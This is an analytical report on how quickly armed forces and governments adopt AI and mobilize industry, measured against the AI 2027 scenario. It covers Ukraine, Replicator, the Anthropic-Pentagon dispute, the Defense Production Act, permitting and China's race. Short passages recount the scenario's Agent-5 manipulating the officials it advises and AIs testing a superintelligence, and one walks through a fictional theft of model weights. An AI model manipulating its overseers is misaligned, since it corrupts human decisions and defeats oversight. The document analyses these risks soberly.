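Ukraine's armed forces adopted AI mainly to counter Russian jamming, which often cut the radio link to an FPV drone in the last few hundred meters. From about 2023, Ukrainian companies sold software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and flies the drone the rest of the way. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of drones that hit from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Yet Ukraine bought only about 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, roughly half a percent of its drone output. In 2025 the Pentagon ordered 33,000 guidance kits for Ukraine from Auterion, for delivery by the end of that year.

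Ukraine therefore took about two years to go from the first working versions to tens of thousands, even though it was fighting for survival and the software multiplied a drone's chance of hitting its target. Its digital battle map, Delta, took longer. The government approved Delta for all the armed forces in February 2023, a year after the full-scale invasion and about six years after volunteers and a military unit began working on it.

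War shortened both processes because a failed drone costs a few hundred dollars, its fault shows up the same day, and developers hear about it directly from the unit that flew it. Missile interceptors and submarine hunters lack these advantages because they cost far more and rarely meet their real targets before a war. And in nearly all of Ukraine's AI-guided attacks, a person still chooses the target.

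American forces have also moved quickly under pressure. The Pentagon displayed LUCAS, a cheap one-way attack drone modeled on Iran's Shahed, in July 2025. According to Seapower's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, announced the first squadron of such drones on December 3, about five months later. But Russia had been launching Shaheds at Ukrainian cities since the autumn of 2022, so the United States took about three years to decide it wanted a similar drone.

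### Replicator and the drone purchases that followed

The Pentagon created Replicator to speed up adoption in response to China, so the program is a fair test of whether fear of China is enough to do that. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, announced that the military would field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest, to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. In January 2025, *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) described the program's prospects as doubtful.

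| Program | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 | Hundreds |
| Drone Dominance | More than 200,000 small drones by 2027 | About 30,000 ordered and 60,000 more planned by September 2026 |
| Deliveries to Central Command in 2026 | No public target | More than 1,300 one-way attack drones, 100 sea drones and 24,000 counter-drone systems |

Replicator's goal was small by the standards of the war in Ukraine, and many of the systems it chose were already on sale. Some still proved unreliable, expensive or slow to manufacture, and the military struggled to find software that could control drones from different makers together.

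Drone Dominance, which began in 2025, tries to avoid these problems by running contests in which soldiers fly the drones and the Pentagon buys from the winners. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* that only 24 percent of drones reached 10 kilometers in the first contest, early in 2026. In the second, in late summer, all 11 models tested at long range reached 15 kilometers. The comparison slightly overstates the improvement, since the second figure covers only models entered for long-range attack, but suppliers clearly improved a great deal in about six months.

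Purchases are further behind. Orders and plans together come to 90,000 drones, or 45 percent of the goal, and the rest depends on two more contests in 2027. The drones also need explosives, and *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones* (Terrill, 2026) reported the list of preferred payloads in June, three months after the first contest's results.

The figures for deliveries to Central Command come from a Pentagon announcement reproduced in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). About 95 percent of the items are defenses against drones. The 1,300 attack drones equal roughly four days of Ukraine's long-range drone production.

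### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a disagreement over contract terms removed one of the most capable AI models from the American armed forces during a war. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. From March 2025 they had a version for national-security work with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations but barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

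That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that lawmakers had not written existing surveillance law with AI in mind. On January 9, 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. On February 24 he gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions.

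Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, giving the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The following morning his negotiator, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

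Michael had justified the designation in a four-page memo, which said that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation and that the company had become hostile in the press. He later added that Anthropic's leaders had proposed, in a December meeting, that the military call them in real time for exceptions to the two bans. Anthropic answered that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary.

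Because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. The cases went in opposite directions:

- In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had punished the company for criticizing it, in violation of the First Amendment, and that the designation was arbitrary.
- In Washington, the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the other designation. The judges were unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

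Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing Claude as a security risk (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, Katsas had called the model unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao had called it a "black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

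Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, since it has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

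The two decisions are partly compatible. The Washington court ruled that the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems. Judge Lin struck down the much wider ban but accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers.

People who expect slow adoption can point out that a supplier's terms and two lawsuits disrupted the use of a model that Hegseth himself said had "exquisite capabilities". They could add that, according to a footnote in *AI 2027*, American computing power can be pooled in the slowdown ending because company leaders cooperate and don't sue. Anthropic, by contrast, sued six days after its formal designation.

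The opposite reading is that the dispute hardly slowed the military. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and Maven's user numbers doubled over the same months. Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers never raised such concerns. Joel Thayer goes further in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain, and that replacing it makes adoption safer for the military, even if the switch takes a few months.

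The second reading fits the events of 2026 better, because several companies had models of similar quality. When one supplier refuses, the military can switch to the next best one and loses about as much time as that supplier lags behind. The loss would be much larger if a single company had a superintelligence, but the government would then have a much stronger reason to force that company to cooperate.

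The dispute also reverses the roles in *AI 2027*, where generals hesitate to remove humans from decisions while the AI and its makers press them to go faster. In 2026 the Pentagon pressed for fewer limits, and the AI company warned that its model wasn't reliable enough. Hegseth's demand that the military be allowed all lawful uses was not a plan to automate command, and American policy still calls for human judgment over the use of force. But political leaders may hold adoption back less than *AI 2027* assumes.

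### Where the time goes, and what a superhuman AI could shorten

Contracting is usually the slowest step in peacetime. The Pentagon plans its budget about two years before it spends the money, and Congress votes on it once a year. The Deputy Secretary didn't order officials to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record", with its own settled place in the budget, until March 2026, almost nine years after Maven began. A superhuman AI could write and check bids in hours, but Congress would still have to approve the spending. Emergency powers could remove most of this delay, so its length depends mainly on how frightened politicians are.

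The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before allowing it to support Top Secret work. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's staff get their personal clearances within about two months, but that is a different and quicker procedure. The delay in vetting companies matters less than it seems, because each company goes through the full process only once and the leading developers will probably have finished it by the time superintelligence arrives.

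The shortage of secure computers is a more lasting problem. A Pentagon official told Harper that the department can't train a model on classified data in commercial data centers, and he called secure computing power one of its biggest challenges. The Pentagon wants Congress to fund government-owned data centers, including small ones in containers near the front. In the story, extra-secure computers for Agent-5 are ready by December 2027. A superintelligence could plan the construction and use each chip more efficiently, but somebody would still have to build and guard the sites.

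Testing starts again with each new model. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to replace the old version with a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate before anyone uses it in operations. If testing took six months, officers in the story's December 2027 would be using Agent-3, OpenBrain's main model in June, while OpenBrain was already running a superintelligence. AI could run the tests much faster, but people would then be relying on one AI to evaluate another, as happens in the slowdown ending, where AIs write most of the tests of the superintelligent Safer-4.

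A country has little data on enemies it has not yet fought. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven's software identified tanks correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow, compared with 84 percent for soldiers. Ukraine doesn't have this problem, since one of its systems alone had collected two million hours of drone video by the end of 2024. A superhuman AI would learn more from less footage and could practice in simulations, so it would shorten this step greatly. It still couldn't train on decoys and disguises that the rival was saving for a war.

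Supply data is messier than targeting data. The Pentagon's AI chief said his department was very good at tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its logistics and procurement records, and he doubted whether its supplies could sustain 13,000 strikes every 38 days for months or years. AI would do well at cleaning up the records, but replacing the missiles would take as long as before.

A superhuman AI would probably save the most time in training. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps spent years learning to use Maven through repeated exercises. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that about 20 of its people could match a targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The rapid spread of GenAI.mil suggests that an AI that understands plain speech and explains itself could make much of that practice unnecessary.

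Doctrine, the written rules on who decides what and how units fight, changes slowly because each change affects many others. If software proposes 340 targets a day, for example, someone has to decide how many minutes a lawyer gets for each one. Since 2012, Pentagon policy has required senior officials to review most weapons that select and attack targets on their own, before development and again before fielding. An AI could draft new rules overnight and test them in thousands of simulated battles, but the people who sign them are responsible for the result and have good reason to take their time.

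The time armed forces need to trust AI is the hardest delay to forecast. In *AI 2027* this delay disappears because Agent-5 gives excellent advice for months and also manipulates the people it advises. Good advice alone might be enough, since officers rely on tools that have worked for them. But judges and officials were calling AI models unpredictable black boxes in 2026, and a single serious failure in combat could set trust back by years. A superhuman AI could shorten this delay more than any other, which is dangerous because a deceptive AI would be as persuasive as an honest one.

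### Wartime speed without a war

The scenario has armed forces adopt AI at roughly wartime speed in 2028, although America and China are not fighting each other. Fear of China also motivated Replicator, which missed its target by roughly a factor of ten, whereas a real war doubled Maven's users in eight months. But the fear in the story is much stronger than it was in 2023, with the mood in the White House as grim as in the worst part of the Cold War. That could justify emergency rules that nobody would have accepted for Replicator.

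If a superintelligence were available, senior commanders could plausibly be taking its advice within weeks, and most headquarters could be using it within six months. Armed forces would probably let it choose targets for cheap drones in less than a year during a war, and in one to three years during peace. Unless fighting had already begun, they seem unlikely within a year to hand it a large part of their forces, including expensive weapons whose failure could start a nuclear war. These are rough judgments based on how armed forces have adopted AI far weaker than Agent-5.

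AI advice alone could influence military decisions before armed forces formally hand them over to AI. An officer who has 340 targets to approve in a day, and who has found the software right for months, may approve whatever it suggests. The officer would still officially make the decision, so it would be hard to date when AI took over.

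## How quickly governments have mobilized industry

Armed forces can adopt only the weapons that somebody has built, and in the scenarios governments use emergency powers to speed up the building. Four such acts matter most:

| Government act | Date in the scenario | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| China opens a centralized AI zone and starts merging its AI companies | Mid-2026 | National computing hubs, from 2022 |
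| The United States starts a government AGI project | 2027 or 2028 | The Manhattan Project, from 1939 |
| The United States pools computing power under the Defense Production Act | November 2027 | Ventilator orders, 2020 |
| Both countries open special economic zones | Announced in February 2028, running by May | Shenzhen, from 1980 |

The AGI project is Aschenbrenner's forecast, and the other three acts come from *AI 2027*.

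### China's centralized zone

The first date, mid-2026, has already passed. In *AI 2027*, that is when China sets up its zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. A group of companies led by DeepCent soon uses almost half the country's AI computing power, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the zone.

Nothing like this had happened publicly by December 2026. Since 2022 the Chinese government has steered new data centers toward eight national computing hubs, many of them in western provinces with cheap power, but the companies still own their own chips and compete with one another. They could be sharing some research in secret. A huge new data center would be harder to hide, as Kokotajlo and his co-authors point out.

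China's policy on robots also relies on competition. In 2023 the industry ministry set a goal of mass-producing humanoids by 2025. In 2025 the government announced a fund meant to attract about 1 trillion yuan ($138 billion) over 20 years for robotics, AI and other new technologies. By that November the state planning agency had warned of a bubble, because more than 150 companies were making humanoids. This approach has given China most of the world's humanoid production without a zone or a merger, so the lack of a zone is weak evidence about how fast China could build weapons.

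### A government AGI project

In *The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects the American AGI project to be under way by late 2026, 2027 or 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and the leading companies would merge "voluntarily", perhaps in a joint venture with the government.

He offers two precedents that moved at very different speeds. In March 2020 the United States went from ignoring Covid to shutting down within weeks, and Congress approved spending worth about 10 percent of GDP two weeks after the President declared an emergency. The government was much slower to act on the atomic bomb. Einstein's letter reached Roosevelt in October 1939, and the full-scale effort began 26 months later, in December 1941. In between, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000, and American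 officials at first ignored a British report of March 1941 that a bomb was possible.

The Covid case shows how fast a government can send out borrowed money. A government AGI project would also have to move people, chips and companies, so the atomic bomb project is the better guide. A congressional advisory commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" program for AGI in November 2024, and 26 months from then is January 2027. Aschenbrenner's dates are reasonable by that precedent.

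The steps governments have taken so far are much smaller. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which he compared to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Energy Department to use AI for scientific research but leaves AGI development to private companies, which were still competing with each other a year later.

### Control of materials and contracts, 1940 to 1943

American officials often invoke the industrial mobilization of the Second World War. S&P Global (2025) reported in July that James Danly, the deputy energy secretary, wanted power infrastructure built at the speed of that mobilization. Factories converted quickly once they had orders and materials, but the government took about three years to gain firm control of both.

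Roosevelt appointed an advisory commission on defense production in May 1940, but it had no chairman and could not give orders. That summer Congress let the Army and Navy negotiate contracts without competitive bidding and put their orders ahead of civilian ones. In January 1941 Roosevelt created a stronger agency, the Office of Production Management, whose two heads had to agree. In August he added another board to settle disputes over scarce materials. In January 1942, a month after Pearl Harbor, he replaced them with the War Production Board, under a single chairman.

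Even this board had trouble controlling the armed forces. In the first half of 1942 they placed about $100 billion of contracts, roughly four-fifths of the country's entire output in 1941. So many orders carried the highest priority that the rating no longer helped factories decide which to fill first, and they ran short of steel and copper. Economists at the board, including Simon Kuznets, calculated that the country couldn't meet the military's targets. After a bitter argument, the military chiefs cut the 1943 program from about $93 billion to $80 billion.

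The Controlled Materials Plan finally solved the problem by giving each agency a fixed amount of steel, copper and aluminum to divide among its contractors, so nobody could place orders without the metal to fill them. The board announced it in November 1942 and put it fully into effect in July 1943, 19 months after Pearl Harbor.

A superintelligence could have done Kuznets's calculation in minutes and tracked every ton of steel. AI is the central planner in the special economic zones of *AI 2027*, and planning may be where it would save the most time. But the hardest part of the 1942 argument was deciding whose program to cut. Generals, governors and companies would still fight over cuts even with an AI's figures, unless they had already agreed to obey it.

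American output also rose enormously during those three years of poor coordination, although slow administration wasted materials and delayed some weapons.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put government orders ahead of all others, allocate scarce materials and facilities, and pay companies to expand. The Pentagon has used it regularly since.

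The best-known recent use of the Defense Production Act was during the COVID-19 pandemic. On March 27, 2020, President Trump told his health secretary to use the act to make General Motors build ventilators. GM had already started work with Ventec, a small ventilator maker, and they shipped the first machines in mid-April. They delivered all 30,000 by about the end of August. The conversion was fast, but Ventec already had a working design, a ventilator is a small product, and GM was willing. The order probably mattered less than the contract and the supply of parts.

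During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US government used the Defense Production Act to secure supplies of N95 masks and pay for new production lines, yet some hospitals were still rationing the masks the following winter. The filter material came from machines that take months to build, so priority orders could determine who got existing masks first but couldn't quickly increase the supply.

The planned use in *AI 2027* looks easier in one way, because the data centers already exist. The President takes computing power from the five trailing companies and sells most of it to OpenBrain, which raises OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20 to 50 percent. If the owners cooperated, OpenBrain could probably start using much of the hardware within weeks, though securing it would take longer.

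The legal basis for a forced sale is weaker. Congress let the act's power to seize property lapse in 1953, so a sale would have to rest on the power to allocate facilities, which no court has tested on this scale. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, without relying on the act, and the Supreme Court ruled against him eight weeks later. In 2026 Anthropic needed almost six months to win its judgment against the Pentagon in California. In AI 2027, DeepCent is only two or three months behind OpenBrain in late 2027, so a lawsuit of either length could use up most of the lead. The scenario avoids the problem by having the companies agree.

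So far the government has used the act in AI mainly as a threat and a source of money. Hegseth raised it in his dispute with Anthropic and then chose a different law. Boudreau (2026) reported in *DOE turns to defense funds to squeeze more from power grid* that the Energy Department began using the act's funds in October 2026 to get more out of the power grid as an older infrastructure grant ran out.

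### Shenzhen and the speed of a zone

Shenzhen is the usual example of what a special economic zone can do. The law creating the zone passed in August 1980, 13 months after China's leaders approved the idea. The area had about 300,000 people, mostly farmers and fishermen. Investors there paid lower taxes and could hire and fire workers and import machinery duty-free. Its economy grew by about 58 percent a year from 1980 to 1984, compared with about 10 percent for China as a whole.

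That is a doubling time of 18 months (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.58 = 1.5 years). It was extraordinary for a city but much slower than the robot zones in *AI 2027*, which start producing robots within about three months and whose economy then doubles in less than a year. Shenzhen also had advantages that a whole country couldn't have. It started from almost nothing, and Hong Kong, just across the border, supplied money, managers and customers. The robot zones could draw on the much larger American or Chinese economy, but they would also be trying to grow much larger than Shenzhen.

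Shenzhen's growth came from more than permission to build. Its builders became famous for adding a floor to a skyscraper every three days, but the whole tower took about three years.

### Permits and land since 2025

No country has opened a zone like the ones in *AI 2027*, though several companies and think tanks have proposed milder versions. OpenAI suggested "AI economic zones" in 2024. Anthropic proposed leasing land from the defense and energy departments to data center builders, which would avoid state and local zoning. It also proposed reviewing the environmental effects of data centers as a group instead of one by one. Britain announced "AI Growth Zones" with faster planning in January 2025.

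The American government has adopted parts of this approach. On July 23, 2025, Trump ordered agencies to shorten reviews and offer federal land for data centers (White House, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, 2025), and the Energy Department named four sites the next day. A year later, the administration was turning over large areas of federal land to data centers and their power plants, partly to get past local opposition, according to *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026), a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists.

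The largest change is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which Trump signed on December 3, 2026. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) describes its main effects. Opponents of a project now have 150 days instead of six years to challenge a federal environmental review, and they can sue only if they commented on the project beforehand. A court that finds a mistake can send the review back for correction but can no longer cancel the approval.

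*How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), by the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favors faster building, calls the deal "the most comprehensive permitting bill yet". Blum's *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (2026) describes it as a major boost for the AI boom, and The Salt Lake Tribune's *Trump signs Mike Lee's bill* (2026) predicts that it will make data centers and energy projects in Utah harder to fight.

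The law falls well short of waiving red tape. Federal reviews continue, and most data centers and factories on private land depend more on state and local permits. Agencies have until June 1, 2027, six months after the law passed, to rewrite their procedures. The zones in *AI 2027* go from announcement to working factories in half that time.

A complete waiver has an American precedent. Since 2005 the Secretary of Homeland Security has been able to set aside any law that slows the building of border barriers, and courts can hear only constitutional objections. The first Trump administration used this power more than 20 times and built about 450 miles of barrier in four years, mostly replacing older fences. The waivers removed the delays caused by environmental law, but other obstacles still took years. Congress had provided less money than the President wanted, and in Texas the government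 had to buy land from private owners one at a time.

### The data center built in a tenth of the time

The Musk data center that Kokotajlo and his co-authors cite went up in Memphis in 2024. His company, xAI, reported that it took 122 days to install 100,000 AI chips. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sold it the chips, said a project like this would normally need three years for planning and delivery of equipment and one year for installation. The ratio is

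122 days ÷ 4 years ≈ 8 percent

which is close to the "about 10%" in *AI 2027*.

Most of that saving came from the first three years, which an existing building and a supplier eager to help greatly shortened. Compared with only the year for installation, 122 days is about three times faster than normal, which is impressive but well short of ten times.

Power was the slowest part. The local grid could at first supply only a small fraction of the roughly 150 megawatts the site needed, so xAI rented gas generators on trailers. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* notes that they cost far more per unit of electricity than a large power plant. xAI ran many of them for about a year before the county granted permits for 15. Building before it had permission let xAI avoid some legal delay, and a waiver would make roughly the same approach legal.

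The case is good evidence that a determined owner with money can shorten planning, contracting and installation. It is much weaker evidence about weapons plants, which, like robot factories, have to make their product instead of buying it finished. Plants that handle explosives also need wide spaces between buildings, and a mistake there can kill people.

It is also easier for one customer to build quickly than for many to do so at once. In 2024 there were enough spare gas generators for one company in a hurry, but a country trying to build hundreds of plants in the same month would soon run out.

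A closer comparison is Hanford, the site in Washington State where the Manhattan Project made plutonium. The Army chose the site in January 1943 and gave the people living there as little as 30 days to leave. The project had top priority for materials and employed tens of thousands of workers. The first reactor started in September 1944, and the first plutonium reached Los Alamos in February 1945. With almost no legal delay, a plant using a completely new process took about two years to make its first product.

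### How much of the schedule is legal delay

Companies publish dates for their modern chip plants, which helps separate legal delays from physical ones. The CHIPS Act, which provided $39 billion for chip manufacturing, became law in August 2022.

| Plant | Announcement to construction | Construction to volume production | Share of time before construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, Arizona | 11 months | 43 months | 20% |
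| TSMC, Kumamoto, Japan | 5 months | 32 months | 14% |
| Micron, New York | 39 months | 4 to 5 years (planned) | 40–45% |

The last column is only a rough measure of legal delay. It can overstate the delay because companies also spend the time before construction on design and finance, or understate it because rules and lawsuits can slow the building work too. The Taiwanese company TSMC took 11 months longer to build in Arizona than in Japan, a difference of about a quarter of the Arizona construction time. Some of that gap probably reflects American rules and a shortage of experienced workers, and some reflects the more advanced chips made in Arizona. John VerWey of Georgetown University found in 2021 that the average time to build an American chip plant had risen from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s. If regulation caused the whole increase, which is unlikely, it would account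 for 28 percent of the 2010s schedule.

Government funding was slow too. TSMC's final CHIPS award came 27 months after the law passed, when its first Arizona plant was about to start volume production. Congress exempted many of the subsidized plants from federal environmental review only in October 2024. Intel has also delayed its first Ohio plant from 2025 to 2030 or later, largely because of weak finances. In wartime a government could solve that problem by guaranteeing orders and by paying for new plants itself and leasing them to manufacturers, as the United States did after 1940.

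For a new plant, then, legal and administrative delay seems to be about a fifth of the schedule in an ordinary case and closer to half in a bad one. If a government waives a share *w* of the schedule and nothing else changes, the project finishes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *w*)

If legal delay takes up 20 percent of a project's schedule, waiving it makes the project 1.25 times faster, and if it takes up 45 percent, 1.8 times faster. Waivers alone could cut the schedule to a tenth only if legal delay made up 90 percent of it. A superhuman manager could also shorten the physical work. But even if it halved the construction time in Arizona and the government waived everything that came before construction, the plant would still take about 21 months.

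Waivers would help least with the step that must happen fastest in *AI 2027*, the conversion of car plants to build the first robots. These plants already have their permits, so very little of the 6 to 10 months that Denain and Rivière allow for a refit is legal delay. The zones would matter more for the new factories that follow in 2029.

### Electricity, transformers and turbines

Power shortages have both legal and physical causes. The White House's *AI Assessment. Power and Permitting* (2025) found that projects completed in 2023 had waited a median of five years to connect to the grid. Grid operators spend much of that time studying requests one after another, and a government could speed up or skip this step for a favored project. But the studies often find that new lines and transformers are needed. In mid-2025 American buyers waited an average of about two and a half years for a large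 transformer, according to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, and makers of large gas turbines had already sold most of their output for the next several years.

In *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the International Energy Agency names slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging as the limits on data center growth. Developers in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland have planned far more than their grids can support, and the agency expects some of those projects to fail. Under the policies governments have announced, it projects that data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, about twice as much as in 2025. AI accounts for about three-quarters of the increase, or roughly 390 terawatt-hours, which is an average of 44 gigawatts.

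Aschenbrenner expects a single trillion-dollar cluster to need 100 gigawatts by about 2030, more than twice the increase the agency projects for AI worldwide. The agency does not assume a national emergency, so growth could exceed its projection, but the comparison shows how far an emergency program would have to go beyond current plans.

The US government's recent measures mostly stretch the existing electricity supply. In September 2026 the Energy Department committed nearly $2 billion to 31 grid projects that it expects to add more than 23 gigawatts of capacity (PBS News, *Energy Department will spend nearly $2 billion to squeeze more electricity*, 2026). In October an emergency order let an electricity distributor tell large customers to switch to backup power if needed (Combs, *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, 2026). Such an order can spread a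 shortage among customers within a day, but adding the new capacity takes years.

A large factory might use tens of megawatts, while the biggest data centers use hundreds or more. Power shortages would therefore mainly delay the capability date or limit how many copies of a superintelligence could run, and would do less to delay the weapons it designed.

Waivers of project reviews also affect the United States more than China. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that China had built about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, while American projects spent years in review. China added more than 400 gigawatts in 2024, mostly solar and wind, and the United States added about 50. Waivers would remove a delay that China has mostly avoided, but China would keep its lead in transformers, machine tools and trained construction crews.

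## US and Chinese conduct in the race, in fact and in exercises

Governments would probably take over data centers and waive their own rules on the scale *AI 2027* describes only if they feared losing to a rival. In the story that rival is China, which is never more than a few months behind. The scenario's dates therefore depend on whether China is really racing, how close it is, and what the US or China would do if it expected to lose.

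### The race in the story

In *AI 2027*, China's leader has long preferred manufacturing to software companies, but in mid-2026 he commits the country to AGI. China then has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, and its own chips are about three years behind the best. Its spies expect only one chance to steal the weights of an American model, the numbers that store what it has learned, so they have to choose between taking Agent-1 immediately and waiting for a better model.

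In AI 2027, China steals the AI model Agent-2 from the US company OpenBrain in February 2027. The thieves use an insider's credentials to control about 25 servers and copy about 4 percent of the model from each. Each piece is roughly 100 gigabytes and takes a couple of minutes to transfer at just under a gigabyte a second. The whole theft takes less than two hours, and OpenBrain notices too late to stop it.

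| Date | China's position | What its leaders do or consider |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | About six months behind | A blockade or invasion of Taiwan |
| February 2027 | Has a copy of Agent-2 | Move forces around Taiwan after American cyberattacks |
| August 2027 | Two months behind | Another theft, action against Taiwan, an arms control treaty |
| November 2027, race ending | Three months behind | Offer large concessions for a pause |
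| December 2027, slowdown ending | Level, with a fifth of OpenBrain's computing power | War, if they can't get a mutual slowdown |

The United States turns down the Chinese offers in August and November. In the slowdown ending, diplomats debate five options in December: doing nothing, going to war, pausing AI development, merging the two countries' research, and creating an international regulator. Engineers on both sides think they could verify an agreement. But neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither trusts the other, so they do nothing.

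### When a lead of months matters

A lead of a few months can mean a large difference in AI capability. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI multiplies OpenBrain's pace of algorithmic progress by 10 in June 2027 and by 25 in August. At those speeds, a two-month lead equals 20 to 50 months of ordinary progress.

But that measures progress in AI research. To become a military lead, it has to last until the leader has weapons in the field. If the leader gets an AI able to design a weapon *L* months before the rival, the leader has the weapon to itself for

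*L* + (rival's months to field it − leader's months to field it)

If the leader is three months ahead but needs 24 months to test, build and adopt a weapon, a rival with better factories that needs only 20 months fields it a month earlier. A lead of a few months is decisive only if the leader can use it almost immediately, for example by hacking, or can stop the rival's program before the rival catches up.

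In the story, officials on both sides believe that small differences in AI will soon mean critical differences in military strength. They act on that belief before anyone has tested it, and real officials might do the same.

### China's stated priorities

China's published goals are mostly about using AI. Its 2017 national plan aimed to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In August 2025, the government's "AI Plus" policy set adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The policy covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. It sets no target date for AGI, though the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to "general artificial intelligence" in April 2023.

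Beijing has not publicly merged China's AI companies, which often release open-weight models that anyone can download, including their American competitors. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that on December 3 Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led the open-weight models on one independent index. Publishing the best models is hard to reconcile with the guarded, centralized Chinese effort in *AI 2027*.

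*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) argues that China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concludes that US-associated actors have almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which gain from policies meant to beat China. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States hasn't consistently acted like a country in a race either, since it has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

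Others think China is racing, or at least pursuing AGI seriously. William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University argued in *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025) that China is seeking AGI by several routes, including AI that learns by acting in the physical world, rather than relying only on ever larger language models. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that his company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called superintelligence the ultimate goal.

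Several Chinese companies want AGI, but the state's published plans mostly emphasize spreading AI through the economy. Those plans are weak evidence of what Beijing will do in 2027 or 2028, because its priorities could change. In *AI 2027*, China's leader also seems uninterested in AGI until he changes his mind. Rendall and colleagues point out that Beijing might feel forced to race if American officials keep saying that a race is under way.

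### How far behind China is

China's supply of models and chips changes more slowly than its policy, and *AI 2027* has been fairly accurate about it. The scenario puts China six months behind in mid-2026. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI compared released models, so the true gap would be wider if American companies kept much stronger models to themselves.

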